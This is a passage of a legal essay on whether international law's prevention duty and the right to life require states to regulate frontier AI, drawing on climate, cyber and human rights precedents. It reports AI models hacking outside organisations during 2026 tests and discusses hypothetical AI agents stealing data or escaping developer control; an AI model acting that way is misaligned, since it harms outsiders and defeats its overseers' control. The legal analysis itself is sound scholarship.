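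So the second step of the argument holds. If a rule covers a certain kind of harm, it still does so when AI is the cause. But this step proves less than it seems to, because it doesn't establish which kinds of harm the rule covers.

As for harm abroad, a contributor to Völkerrechtsblog observes that people in Nairobi can be using a model seconds after a company trains it in Silicon Valley. The contributor concludes that the world needs a new international organisation for AI, so the same fact can also support a call for new institutions.

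Most harm would probably come after a company releases a model, but testing can harm outsiders too. In the summer of 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their models had inadvertently hacked other organisations during tests, according to *AI accountability* in the International Bar Association's IBA Global Insight. The prevention duty applies to such a hack only if its effects cross a border, and many would be too minor to count as significant harm. But a government can no longer safely assume that a model is harmless before release.

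The tests are directly relevant to AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or making purchases, with little human supervision. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written at the non-profit Partnership on AI, international law "arguably" requires a state to exercise care when it allows people to develop and deploy agents on its territory. The state would have to try to prevent harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other governments, whether an agent malfunctioned or someone misused it.

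The qualifier "arguably" is warranted because the article concedes two difficulties. An agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. The lack of attribution would not defeat a due diligence claim, as the climate opinion shows. Foreseeability is a more serious problem, but it becomes less serious as incidents accumulate. After the hacks of 2026, a government could hardly claim it was unforeseeable that an agent under test would break into someone else's computers.

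AI companies' own public warnings may also count as notice. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton argue that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Koh is a Yale law professor who held prominent posts in the US State Department, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Coco and de Souza Dias cite Walton, among others, for applying the no-harm principle to cyberattacks.

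The warnings support the argument that states knew or should have known of the risk. If the head of an American company publicly says that its technology could cause a catastrophe, the United States will struggle to claim that it had no reason to investigate. But a call to regulate does not by itself show that a duty already exists, since people also call for regulation where they think no law applies.

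### Solar geoengineering

Lawyers make the same kind of argument about other new technologies, such as solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. It might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and if the spraying stopped, temperatures would jump. Nobody has deployed it at scale, and no treaty deals with it specifically.

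Sulyok argues that the prevention duty limits this technology before any harm occurs, and describes three readings of the duty. The strictest requires states to give up a technology that would cause significant harm across borders. The middle reading allows them to develop it if they adopt safeguards such as impact assessment and transparency. The weakest allows them to proceed and requires only that they deal with the side effects. Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because it preserves too little of the idea of prevention, and thinks there are strong arguments that customary international law already makes deployment unlawful.

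Sulyok finds parallels in the regulation of AI. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses outright, as the strictest reading would, while a 2024 Council of Europe convention allows AI subject to human rights safeguards. These rules show that law can limit a technology in advance. But governments and legislators chose to write them, so they don't show that customary international law imposes such limits on its own.

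Sulyok also concedes that no court had yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no material harm had occurred. The Costa Rican road case comes close, but the Court found a breach of the narrower duty to assess the risk. The climate opinion, issued two months after the article, supports Sulyok's view that carelessness can itself be a breach, although climate change was already causing visible harm by then.

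The comparison with AI holds for when the duty should take effect. In both fields, a few actors could put the whole world at risk and the worst harm might be irreversible, so a duty that applied only after such harm would be almost useless.

Sulyok argues that a few states cannot escape the duty by agreeing among themselves to expose everyone else to harm, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on a state that has not consented to it. If the United States and China signed a treaty permitting risky training runs, they would still owe Kenya or Brazil whatever custom already requires. They would also find it hard to change the custom, because a new customary rule must reflect the practice of the states it specially affects. Sulyok, following the ICJ judge Christopher Weeramantry, counts both the likely victims and the states that have the technology as specially affected.

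The comparison between geoengineering and AI fails because the harms differ in kind. Altered rainfall and a thinner ozone layer are environmental damage, so Sulyok's argument about geoengineering would hold even if the prevention duty covered no other kind of harm. The ILC also advised in 2021 that states should carry out any large-scale modification of the atmosphere cautiously, openly and subject to impact assessment, but it has issued no comparable guidance on AI.

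Spraying particles would change the weather directly, while an AI model usually does harm only if it malfunctions or someone misuses it, and most of its uses may be harmless. This makes it much harder to argue that customary international law forbids developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Sulyok's middle reading applies better to AI, because a state could require safeguards without deciding that every use of the technology is unacceptable.

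### Private space activity

Private spaceflight also resembles AI, in that companies carry out much of the dangerous activity, the technology changes quickly, and many of the international standards are not binding. In McGill University's *With Due Diligence*, the space lawyer Kuan-Wei Chen argues that the requirements in the ICJ's climate opinion, such as assessing risks and consulting other states, carry over to space. These requirements would make sense for frontier AI too.

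But space lawyers start from a treaty. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and China have both joined, requires a state to authorise and continually supervise its companies' activities in space. Article IX requires states to consult before an activity that might harmfully interfere with those of other states. Chen uses due diligence to interpret these articles and work out how much they require of a state.

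A state that complained about a private American AI model would first have to prove that the United States had a duty to supervise it. For a private American satellite, the Outer Space Treaty already establishes that duty, so the complaining state would have to argue only about whether the supervision was good enough.

Opponents could reply that governments wrote a duty to supervise space companies into Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty but have written no such duty for AI companies, which might suggest that they did not think customary law was enough. Supporters can answer that the ICJ has since found a duty to regulate private operators in customary law, without relying on a clause like Article VI, though only for harm to the environment.

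## The case that the duty does not reach AI

Opponents of a duty over AI argue that a state owes due diligence only where a specific rule of international law requires it, and that states have made such a rule for the environment but not for AI. They can therefore accept everything the ICJ said about the climate. The fullest version of this argument, by Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, is about cyber operations. Kenny maintains that due diligence is always attached to some other duty and cannot create obligations in a new field by itself.

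Supporters rely heavily on *Corfu Channel*, which Kenny reads narrowly. Foreign ships have a right to cross a state's coastal waters peacefully, known as innocent passage, and Albania had a matching duty not to hamper them. On this reading, the Court's statement that a state must not knowingly allow harmful use of its territory applies only if the claimant can point to an established right. Kenny also cites the 2007 genocide judgment, in which the ICJ said that the content of a duty to prevent "varies from one instrument to another" and declined to lay down a general rule for all such duties.

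*Corfu Channel* doesn't fit well with the reading that the duty is only part of the law of navigation. The Court gave three grounds for Albania's duty to warn the ships: considerations of humanity, freedom of maritime communication, and the duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of territory. It is unlikely to have listed the last one separately if it belonged only to the law of navigation. The Court also quoted that last ground in its climate opinion, which came after Kenny wrote and does not concern innocent passage. But a state whose citizens died in an epidemic would still have to name the right at stake, and sovereignty over its territory is the obvious candidate.

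### Harm through "physical consequences"

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles give opponents a more precise argument, because Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". According to the commentary in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), this phrase is meant to exclude harm from a state's economic and social policies, such as a rise in interest rates that causes a recession in a neighbouring country. The activity itself must have "a physical quality", and the harm must follow from that quality by a law of nature, not from a later policy decision. For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war.

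This limit concerns only how an activity causes harm. The articles define harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment", so deaths from a virus would count. The table applies the limit to several ways AI might harm another country.

| Event | Physical effect abroad? | Without a later human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-run laboratory accidentally releases a virus that spreads abroad | Yes | Yes |
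| A model helps someone make a virus, and they release it | Yes | No |
| A faulty AI system shuts down a foreign power grid | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent steals a foreign company's data | Probably not | Yes, if nobody told it to |
| A political group uses AI to manipulate foreign voters | No | No |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Depends on what it does | Yes |

The articles would almost certainly exclude manipulation of opinion. The commentary also requires effects that can be measured "by factual and objective standards", and it is very hard to measure how many votes a propaganda campaign changed. The articles would exclude most data theft too. They fit accidents best, such as a system escaping control and damaging machinery or killing people.

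Even then, opponents could say that a model is only information, not something physical. Supporters could reply that a program that opens a circuit breaker does so through electrical signals, with no human decision between the program and the blackout. If a court accepted that reply, the articles would cover some of the most serious accidents AI could cause.

The deliberately released virus is harder to cover, although the harm is plainly physical, because a person has to decide to make and release it, much as a government has to decide to use its stockpiled weapons. Supporters might answer that a criminal's choice is not a "policy decision", but the Commission also required the harm to follow by a law of nature, which this harm does not. For deliberate misuse, a claimant would do better to rely on *Corfu Channel*, where Albania was responsible even though the Court could not establish who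 had laid the mines.

The limit may not be part of customary law, since, as Coco and de Souza Dias point out, the Commission adopted it to keep its project manageable. Other parts of the commentary help those who argue that the duty covers AI. The Commission refused to list the hazardous activities it had in mind, partly because "fast evolving technology" would soon make any list out of date. It said that a state must keep trying to identify dangerous activities, and that risk is judged by what a properly informed observer would have seen, even if the people running the activity saw no danger.

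### What states have said about cyberattacks

The dispute over cyber operations is the nearest precedent for AI. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on norm 13(c), under which states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers and networks. The experts classed the norm as voluntary and non-binding, and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus.

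A later expert group repeated the norm in 2021, with the agreement of all five permanent members of the Security Council. It added that a state that learns of such an act is expected to take reasonable and feasible steps against it. A parallel working group, open to every UN member, could not agree to mention due diligence in its final report that year, even as a voluntary norm. Kenny concludes from this history that states do not consider themselves legally bound.

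But a voluntary norm can repeat what the law already requires. The 2021 experts wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other". Both groups also worked by consensus, so a few governments could keep any mention of a legal duty out of the text. National statements are better evidence of what each government believes.

*Due diligence*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects these statements. At least seventeen of the states it covers treat due diligence in cyberspace as a legal duty, including France, Germany, Japan and Costa Rica. The African Union took the same view in a common position in January 2024. In November 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* committed all 27 member states to the view that a failure of due diligence may be an internationally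 wrongful act.

No official count of supporters seems to exist. The 27 EU members, the African Union's 55, Australia, Costa Rica, Japan, Norway and Switzerland add up to 87. This probably overstates the support, because some governments may have joined a common position without giving the point much thought. The *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports that over 100 states have published a position on international law in cyberspace, but that figure includes states that reject a binding duty.

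Fewer states oppose the duty than support it, but the opponents include the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers. In 2021 it said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to show that due diligence is a "general obligation under international law". That position extends well beyond cyberspace. The United States did add that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. The United Kingdom and Israel also deny that a binding cyber rule exists, and New Zealand is not yet convinced that one does. Canada is still studying the matter, and Singapore has asked for more clarity.

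The United States once took a very different position. In the *Alabama* arbitration, as the International Law Commission recounts, it argued that diligence should be proportioned to "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". By that standard, it would owe more care over AI than almost any other state. But it was interpreting a treaty, so the argument does not commit it to a duty under customary international law.

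China has used stronger language than the United States. Its 2021 position is that no state "shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. "Shall" is the usual word for an obligation, and "interests" is broader than the legal rights protected in *Corfu Channel*. However, the sentence does not mention due diligence or customary law. Another state could quote it against China after an AI-driven cyberattack, but it would only weakly support a claim that China must regulate the training of AI models.

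### Stopping attacks and preventing them

Most governments that accept a due diligence duty in cyberspace understand it narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by an international group of experts convened under a NATO initiative, also defines the duty narrowly. The experts agreed unanimously that it already binds states. Under their Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

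The American law professors Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts, quoted in the Lieber Institute commentary, call this a "minimally intrusive" version of due diligence. They note that the experts required knowledge of the operation and a high level of harm, and recognised no duty to prevent or even monitor. The Council of the European Union also rejects any duty of preventive monitoring. Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity", but sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

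A duty of this kind would do little about dangerous AI. The United States would have to act once it learned that a gang on its territory was using a model to attack foreign hospitals, but it would not have to make the developer test the model beforehand. Ireland's version would require more, because a state would have to take reasonable preventive measures once it was aware of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction intend a harmful operation. But training a model is not an operation against anyone, and a developer's general warning about misuse would not identify anyone with that intention.

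Supporters answer, with good reason, that the arguments for keeping the cyber duty narrow mostly do not apply to AI developers. When Israel explained why environmental rules don't suit cyberspace, it contrasted a polluting power plant, which the state usually controls or at least oversees, with a network that is "mostly private and decentralized". A company training a frontier model is also private, but otherwise it is more like the power plant. There are only a few such companies, they need enormous data centres, and a government can inspect them without monitoring everyone's internet traffic. But once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, which makes the comparison with cyberspace much stronger.

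### Could the duty make conflict more likely?

Jensen and Watts also object in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* that such a duty could destabilise relations between states. For example, a breach could lead to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply with the law. Denmark and Switzerland both think that a breach of cyber due diligence can justify countermeasures, and Switzerland would allow them inside or outside cyberspace.

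Suppose an American AI system damaged Chinese infrastructure, and China concluded that the United States had supervised the developer carelessly. China might claim a right to disrupt the developer's data centre as a countermeasure. The United States would probably see this as an attack, and no court would have ruled on whether the United States had breached any duty.

The law does restrict such responses. Countermeasures may not involve force, and the Council of the European Union adds that they must be proportionate and reversible and must end when the breach ends. Without the duty, injured states might also be less likely to get a lawful remedy. Japan and Norway value due diligence because it lets a victim hold a state responsible without proving that its government was behind an attack. Estonia thinks international law would leave victims "defenceless" without the duty.

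The risk of conflict is a reason not to want the duty, but it doesn't show that the duty is absent from current law. It may help explain why some governments hesitate to accept it. According to Kenny, Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual projects, observed in 2015 that legal rules protecting a state's networks would also restrict its own cyber operations. A government that wants to hold back its rivals' AI companies while its own move quickly faces a similar choice.

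In his July 2026 Lieber Institute commentary, Jensen argues that the ICJ's climate opinion has no direct effect on the cyber debate, because the Court confined itself to the environment, but that it "creates a pathway" for expanding the duty. He regards this as a danger because states might have to monitor their networks, regulate private companies more closely, and act on plausible signs of risk. A duty to notify and consult would probably also have prohibited operations such as Stuxnet, the malware inserted into Iran's nuclear facilities.

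Jensen also notes that some writers want to treat cyberspace as a digital commons. He warns that if courts accepted this, any state might be able to complain of a breach, even one that had suffered no harm.

Jensen's commentary supports opponents on the law as it stands, because the climate opinion is not a ruling on cyberattacks, let alone on AI. But Jensen does not suggest that the Court's reasoning cannot be extended to other fields, and his practical worries are mainly about surveillance and covert operations. A duty to license and test a handful of AI developers would interfere much less with either.

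### Practice and *opinio juris*

Opponents can also point out that states have done little that would count toward a customary rule on AI. Lando (2023), in *Limits of Deduction in the Identification of Customary International Law*, recalls the ICJ's test that state practice should be "extensive and virtually uniform" and should show a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. No government appears to have publicly accused another of breaching the prevention duty by failing to control AI development. Governments do regulate AI, but they may do so only to protect their own citizens, and Kenny notes that measures adopted only for policy reasons do not count toward custom.

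The lack of accusations is fairly weak evidence by itself, because no AI disaster has yet given a state a strong reason to make one. The cyber record is harder for supporters of the duty to explain. Harmful operations cross borders constantly, yet Kenny knows of no state that has carried out cybersecurity work because it thought due diligence obliged it to. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (2024), however, draws on a study of state practice and *opinio juris* and finds binding minimum standards as well as non-binding best practices.

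Supporters of the duty reply that AI does not need a separate customary rule if a general rule already covers it. The ICJ reasoned this way about the climate. *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) describes the Court as having identified the duty "by deduction from more general obligations". States must prevent significant harm to the environment, and the climate system is part of the environment, so states must prevent significant harm to the climate system. Verfassungsblog welcomes the result and contrasts this approach with the many earlier rulings in which the Court carefully weighed state practice.

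The same deduction works for AI only if it starts from the broader rule that the two sides disagree about, so it cannot settle the matter. Some of the cyber statements may be the best evidence for the broader rule. Finland, for example, told a UN working group in 2020 that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for activities that seriously harm other states, "whether using ICTs or otherwise". Costa Rica has gone further by regarding the duty in Article 3 of the ILC's articles as customary law and applying it to non-physical harm, including disinformation campaigns that harm individuals. Neither statement is about AI, but a government that holds such a view would need a special reason to exclude it.

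Mayer, a law professor at the University of Reading, criticizes the Court for giving no clear method for deciding whether a state has complied, though he does not object to the deduction. He is harsher in *Advisory proceedings on climate change* (2026), where he writes that the climate opinions "struggle to reach findings that are neither obvious nor dubious". He blames this on the courts being asked for more than they can deliver, and warns that such requests could erode the courts' credibility.

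This criticism would apply with more force to AI. Mayer suggests that a court could look for signs of diligence, such as whether a state sets climate targets and adopts policies consistent with them. But many of these signs come from the climate treaties, which have no equivalent for AI. Still, a court can apply a vague duty in extreme cases. As Mayer recounts, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2024 that Switzerland had breached its human rights obligations because of "critical lacunae" in its climate policy. If a prevention duty covers AI, a government that had read credible warnings about its developers' models and required no safety tests would have a similar gap in its policy.

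### What would settle the disagreement

Government statements about the ILC's new project on due diligence would be the easiest evidence to obtain. If many states told the General Assembly's legal committee that due diligence covers AI development, and few objected, the case for a duty would be much stronger. Statements by the United States and China would matter especially, since they have most of the technology and would bear most of the burden. A text from the Commission would also strengthen the case if it dropped the "physical consequences" limit, particularly if governments accepted the change. If the text kept the limit for due diligence in general, opponents of the limit could no longer dismiss it as something adopted for convenience in the 2001 project.

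A protest after a real incident would probably be better evidence than either, because both governments would have something to lose by taking a legal position. In 1986 a chemical accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. A similar admission about an AI company would strongly support a duty. If the home state instead paid compensation but expressly denied any legal obligation, the payment would do little to establish one.

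## The argument from the right to life

Human rights law offers a second basis for a duty over AI. Lawyers dispute whether the prevention duty covers harm outside the environment, but the right to life protects people whatever the danger. States also owe individuals, including their own residents, a duty to protect that right, so in some places a person or group could bring a complaint without waiting for a government to do so.

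The right to life appears in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, and in regional treaties for Europe, the Americas and Africa. It forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, and courts have held that it also requires them to protect people from other dangers. In 2004, for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right by failing to fix a known danger at a rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities in 1991 that methane could explode there, and in 1993 an explosion killed thirty-nine people.

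The state's duty to protect life covers harm caused by private businesses. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, found that Paraguay had violated the right to life of a farmer who died after nearby large farms sprayed pesticides without proper state control. Claimants can also use the right against dangers that its drafters never considered. *Interlinkages between Human Rights, Climate Action and Due Diligence Obligations of States* (Subedi, 2025) recounts that the older human rights treaties contain no environmental rights, so people suing over climate change relied on the right to life and similar rights.

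### From precaution to a duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the right to life to the risk of human extinction from AI. They begin with the precautionary approach, which they regard as a general principle of international law that covers dangerous technology, including AI, as well as pollution.

Companies have no binding obligations under international human rights law, and the UN's guiding principles for business do not create any. But states must protect life from private parties, and even from threats nobody intended. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for failing to protect a town from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must also guard against an AI system that has escaped human control.

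The argument next combines precaution with the right to life. In General Comment 36, its 2019 interpretation of the right, the Human Rights Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and adds that a state may be in breach even if nobody dies. The Committee also endorses the precautionary approach by name when it discusses environmental threats. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI now because the probability that it will cause extinction is not zero. They leave the form of regulation to others, but cite European case law that requires rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities.

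### Whether precaution applies outside environmental law

The claim that precaution is a general principle is the easiest to attack. Druzin and colleagues show that it appears in many environmental treaties, and they cite agreements on chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety as evidence that it has spread. But there is considerable doubt in their footnotes. In 2011 the seabed chamber of ITLOS saw only "a trend" toward making precaution part of customary international law. The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had written in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

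Some of the health examples also allow a state to act under uncertainty without requiring it to. Under the WTO's food safety agreement, a member "may provisionally adopt" protective measures when the science is incomplete. The EU's courts have required authorities to act, but under EU law. On the weaker reading, which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, precaution would help a state defend its AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but would not help anyone make a reluctant state adopt them.

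Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the ICJ declined to adopt it in *Pulp Mills*.

The argument can succeed without a general principle of precaution, because human rights bodies have made precaution part of the right to life itself. Most of their statements on precaution concern the environment, but the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 also addresses autonomous weapons. The Committee takes the view that states should not develop these weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life.

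A European judgment of January 2025, *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, gives the argument stronger support. Criminal groups had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades in part of Campania, near Naples, and the Italian authorities knew. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life. It held that Italy had a duty to protect people even though the pollution's effect on any particular person's health was scientifically uncertain, because an important part of that duty is to investigate the risk. A court could apply the same reasoning to a government that excused its inaction on AI by saying that nobody knew how dangerous the models were. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the waste in Campania was already in the ground and only its effects on people were uncertain.

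### A risk that nobody can put a number on

Druzin and colleagues accept that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, and that there is no scientific consensus on its probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their case depends on the harm being large enough to make up for the lack of an agreed probability.

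A court would probably require more than a nonzero chance of disaster, since people can imagine how almost any new technology might cause one. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint from a woman who feared that the particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes that destroyed the Earth. The judges held that she had to explain coherently how the harm could happen, however great it would be.

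A claimant could offer much better evidence of danger from AI. Physicists at CERN had studied the black holes and rejected the danger, but many of the people who build AI believe it is dangerous. A White House research plan of 2023 listed among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' fears about existential risk (Reuters, *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, 2026). A claimant could also cite the hacks that AI models carried out during tests that summer.

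Timing is a further obstacle. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a killing that the police had failed to prevent, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that the duty now covers more distant threats, citing a 2022 case in which Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about Australia's climate policy. The Committee considered a danger ten to fifteen years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It did find that Australia had violated their rights to home, family life and culture.

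That case therefore supports a complaint about AI less than Druzin and colleagues suggest. A government could argue that it too still has time. A complainant could reply that AI may leave less time. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

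Opponents of regulation also object to its cost. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law requires cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to achieve the protection, and does not let a state weigh lives against growth. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

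This answer gives too little weight to the burden on states, because General Comment 36 does not require measures that impose a disproportionate one. Uncertain evidence of a huge danger can easily justify safety tests and incident reports, which are a small burden compared with the harm. It is a much weaker basis for claiming that the right to life already forbids a state to let anyone train a more capable model.

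A claimant might do better to leave out extinction and rely on a specific threat to life, such as a model that can help a novice make a virus. A court could then rule without taking a position on superhuman machines.

### People in other countries

Druzin and colleagues say that a state "clearly" owes these duties to people abroad when the threat to their lives comes from its territory. A 2017 advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which Colombia requested about environmental harm, supports their view. The court advised that people abroad fall within a state's jurisdiction if an activity in that state's territory causes the violation of their rights, because the state controls the activity even though it doesn't control the people. General Comment 36 likewise covers activities, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the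 lives of people outside the state's territory.

The European Court of Human Rights disagrees. In *Duarte Agostinho*, decided on 9 April 2024, six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other European states. The Court rejected the claims against the foreign states because the applicants were not within their jurisdiction. It feared that accepting jurisdiction would make each state answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. It also rejected the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

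This fear applies at least as strongly to AI, since people use the same model in nearly every country. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, someone in Kenya harmed by a British company's model could not complain to the Court that the United Kingdom had supervised the company carelessly. The same is true of someone in France, even though both countries have joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

The United States rejects the wider view too. The Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the American government takes this to mean that both conditions must be met. In its 2017 comments on a draft of General Comment 36, it also objected to the Committee's proposals on private conduct.

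The dispute over whether a state must protect the lives of people abroad affects who may complain of a breach more than it affects the duty itself. An engineered epidemic or an uncontrolled AI system would also kill people in the developer's own country, so a state that owes protection only to its own residents already has a reason to regulate. The prevention duty does not give the state that reason, because it protects only other states.

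### Who could complain, and about whom

On the same day as *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court ruled against Switzerland's climate policy in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a case brought by four older Swiss women and an association with more than 2,000 members. The vote was sixteen to one, but the Court relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide whether the right to life applied. It also rejected Switzerland's argument that its small share of world emissions excused it. By the same reasoning, a government with no leading AI developers might still have to take reasonable steps to protect its residents from models made abroad.

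The Court rejected the four women's individual complaints because they had not shown that they were exposed to climate harm with the particular intensity it requires. Extinction from AI would affect everyone, so any individual would find it very hard to pass such a test. But the Court let the association sue on its members' behalf, partly because climate change is a common concern of humankind and its burdens fall on future generations. Both reasons seem to apply to AI. The Court has been reluctant to extend this exception, though, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it rejected the associations' complaints about toxic waste.

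Which body a person can turn to depends on the treaties that the state has joined.

| Complaint against | European Court of Human Rights | UN Human Rights Committee | Inter-American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Commission only, not the Court |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| An EU member state | Yes | Yes | No |

The Committee can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have joined a separate protocol to the Covenant. All the EU states have joined, but the United States and the United Kingdom have not. If a French or German company's model caused a death abroad, the victim's relatives might be able to bring a case to the Committee after trying the national courts, because the Committee accepts that states have duties to people in other countries. The Committee's findings carry authority but are not binding in the way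 a judgment of the European Court is.

The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so the Inter-American Court cannot hear a case against it. Anyone can still petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which applies the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man to the United States and makes recommendations. The precedent is discouraging, because in 2006 the Commission declined to process a petition in which Inuit people blamed American emissions for the damage warming was doing to their way of life.

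China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and it belongs to no regional human rights court. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary international law and so binds every state. That may well be true of the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is less clear that custom also requires states to regulate companies as a precaution. Even if it does, custom does not give individuals a body to complain to. Claims between states follow separate rules.

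The right to life is easiest to enforce against European states and hardest against the United States and China. The United Kingdom is the most interesting target in between, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and British residents can apply to the European Court of Human Rights once they have exhausted the British courts. National courts may matter more than international ones. In 2019, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

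### What the UN human rights office asks of states

The UN human rights office published a report on AI and states' obligations on 18 June 2026. It did so under a 2025 UN Human Rights Council resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which the Council adopted without a vote. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the office treats due diligence over AI as an application of a much older standard, which it traces to *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*.

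The office says a state must act once it knows or ought to know of a risk, and cannot plead ignorance of dangers that researchers have documented. It also adopts the "enhanced due diligence" that the Inter-American Court set out in its 2025 opinion on the climate emergency. García Salamanca describes this as requiring thorough assessment of future risks using the best available science, along with independent monitoring, transparency and access to a remedy.

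CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that states must regulate private companies throughout the supply chain, including developers and the firms that provide data and infrastructure. OHCHR wants states to require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use. It also wants people to be able to challenge decisions made with AI and have a human review them. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that governments should close gaps in the rules for buying AI, remove excessive trade secrecy claims that block access to justice, and cooperate on cross-border risks.

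The office's firmest recommendation is that, as a precaution, a state should refrain from deploying an AI system or prohibit its use altogether if it cannot reduce the risks enough. García Salamanca takes this to mean that the state must show that deployment is safe. But the office singles out policing, border control, welfare and the military, where the main dangers include discrimination, surveillance and automated mistakes. This is good support for a state duty to supervise AI companies but weaker support for the argument about extinction, and it does not establish that precaution can forbid a training run.

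Three months later, in an open letter of 14 September 2026, Türk addressed frontier AI directly. He named the right to life among the rights that unchecked AI development threatens and wrote that states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly. He called on these states to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make human rights due diligence mandatory for companies. Türk cannot turn these requests into law, and García Salamanca notes that the report by Türk's office proposes no binding way to enforce its recommendations. But Türk identified China and the United States in the letter as being at the forefront, which would make it harder for either government to say later that it could not have foreseen a threat to life.

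## What due diligence would require of a state with leading AI developers

If a court accepted that states owe each other a duty of care over AI, it would still have to decide how much care a particular government owed and whether that government had met that standard. No AI treaty sets a common goal like the climate treaties' 1.5°C limit, so the court would have to work out the standard from the general law on due diligence and the scientific evidence.

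### What raises or lowers the standard

Samantha Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, starts with a minimum that every state must meet. It must behave like a well-organised government, with laws and officials able to supervise dangerous activities. Above that minimum, six factors determine how much more care a state owes:

- what it knew, or should have known, about the danger
- its technical, financial and human capacity to act
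- its control over the source of the danger
- the probability of harm
- the severity of the harm
- the vulnerability of the people at risk

The ICJ's climate opinion lists many of the same factors. The United States would owe a great deal of care over AI on nearly all of them. It is rich, has many of the world's best AI engineers, and has the leading American companies' offices and many of their data centres on its territory. China has comparable capacity and probably tighter control over its companies. A poor country whose only developer adapts other developers' models would owe much less.

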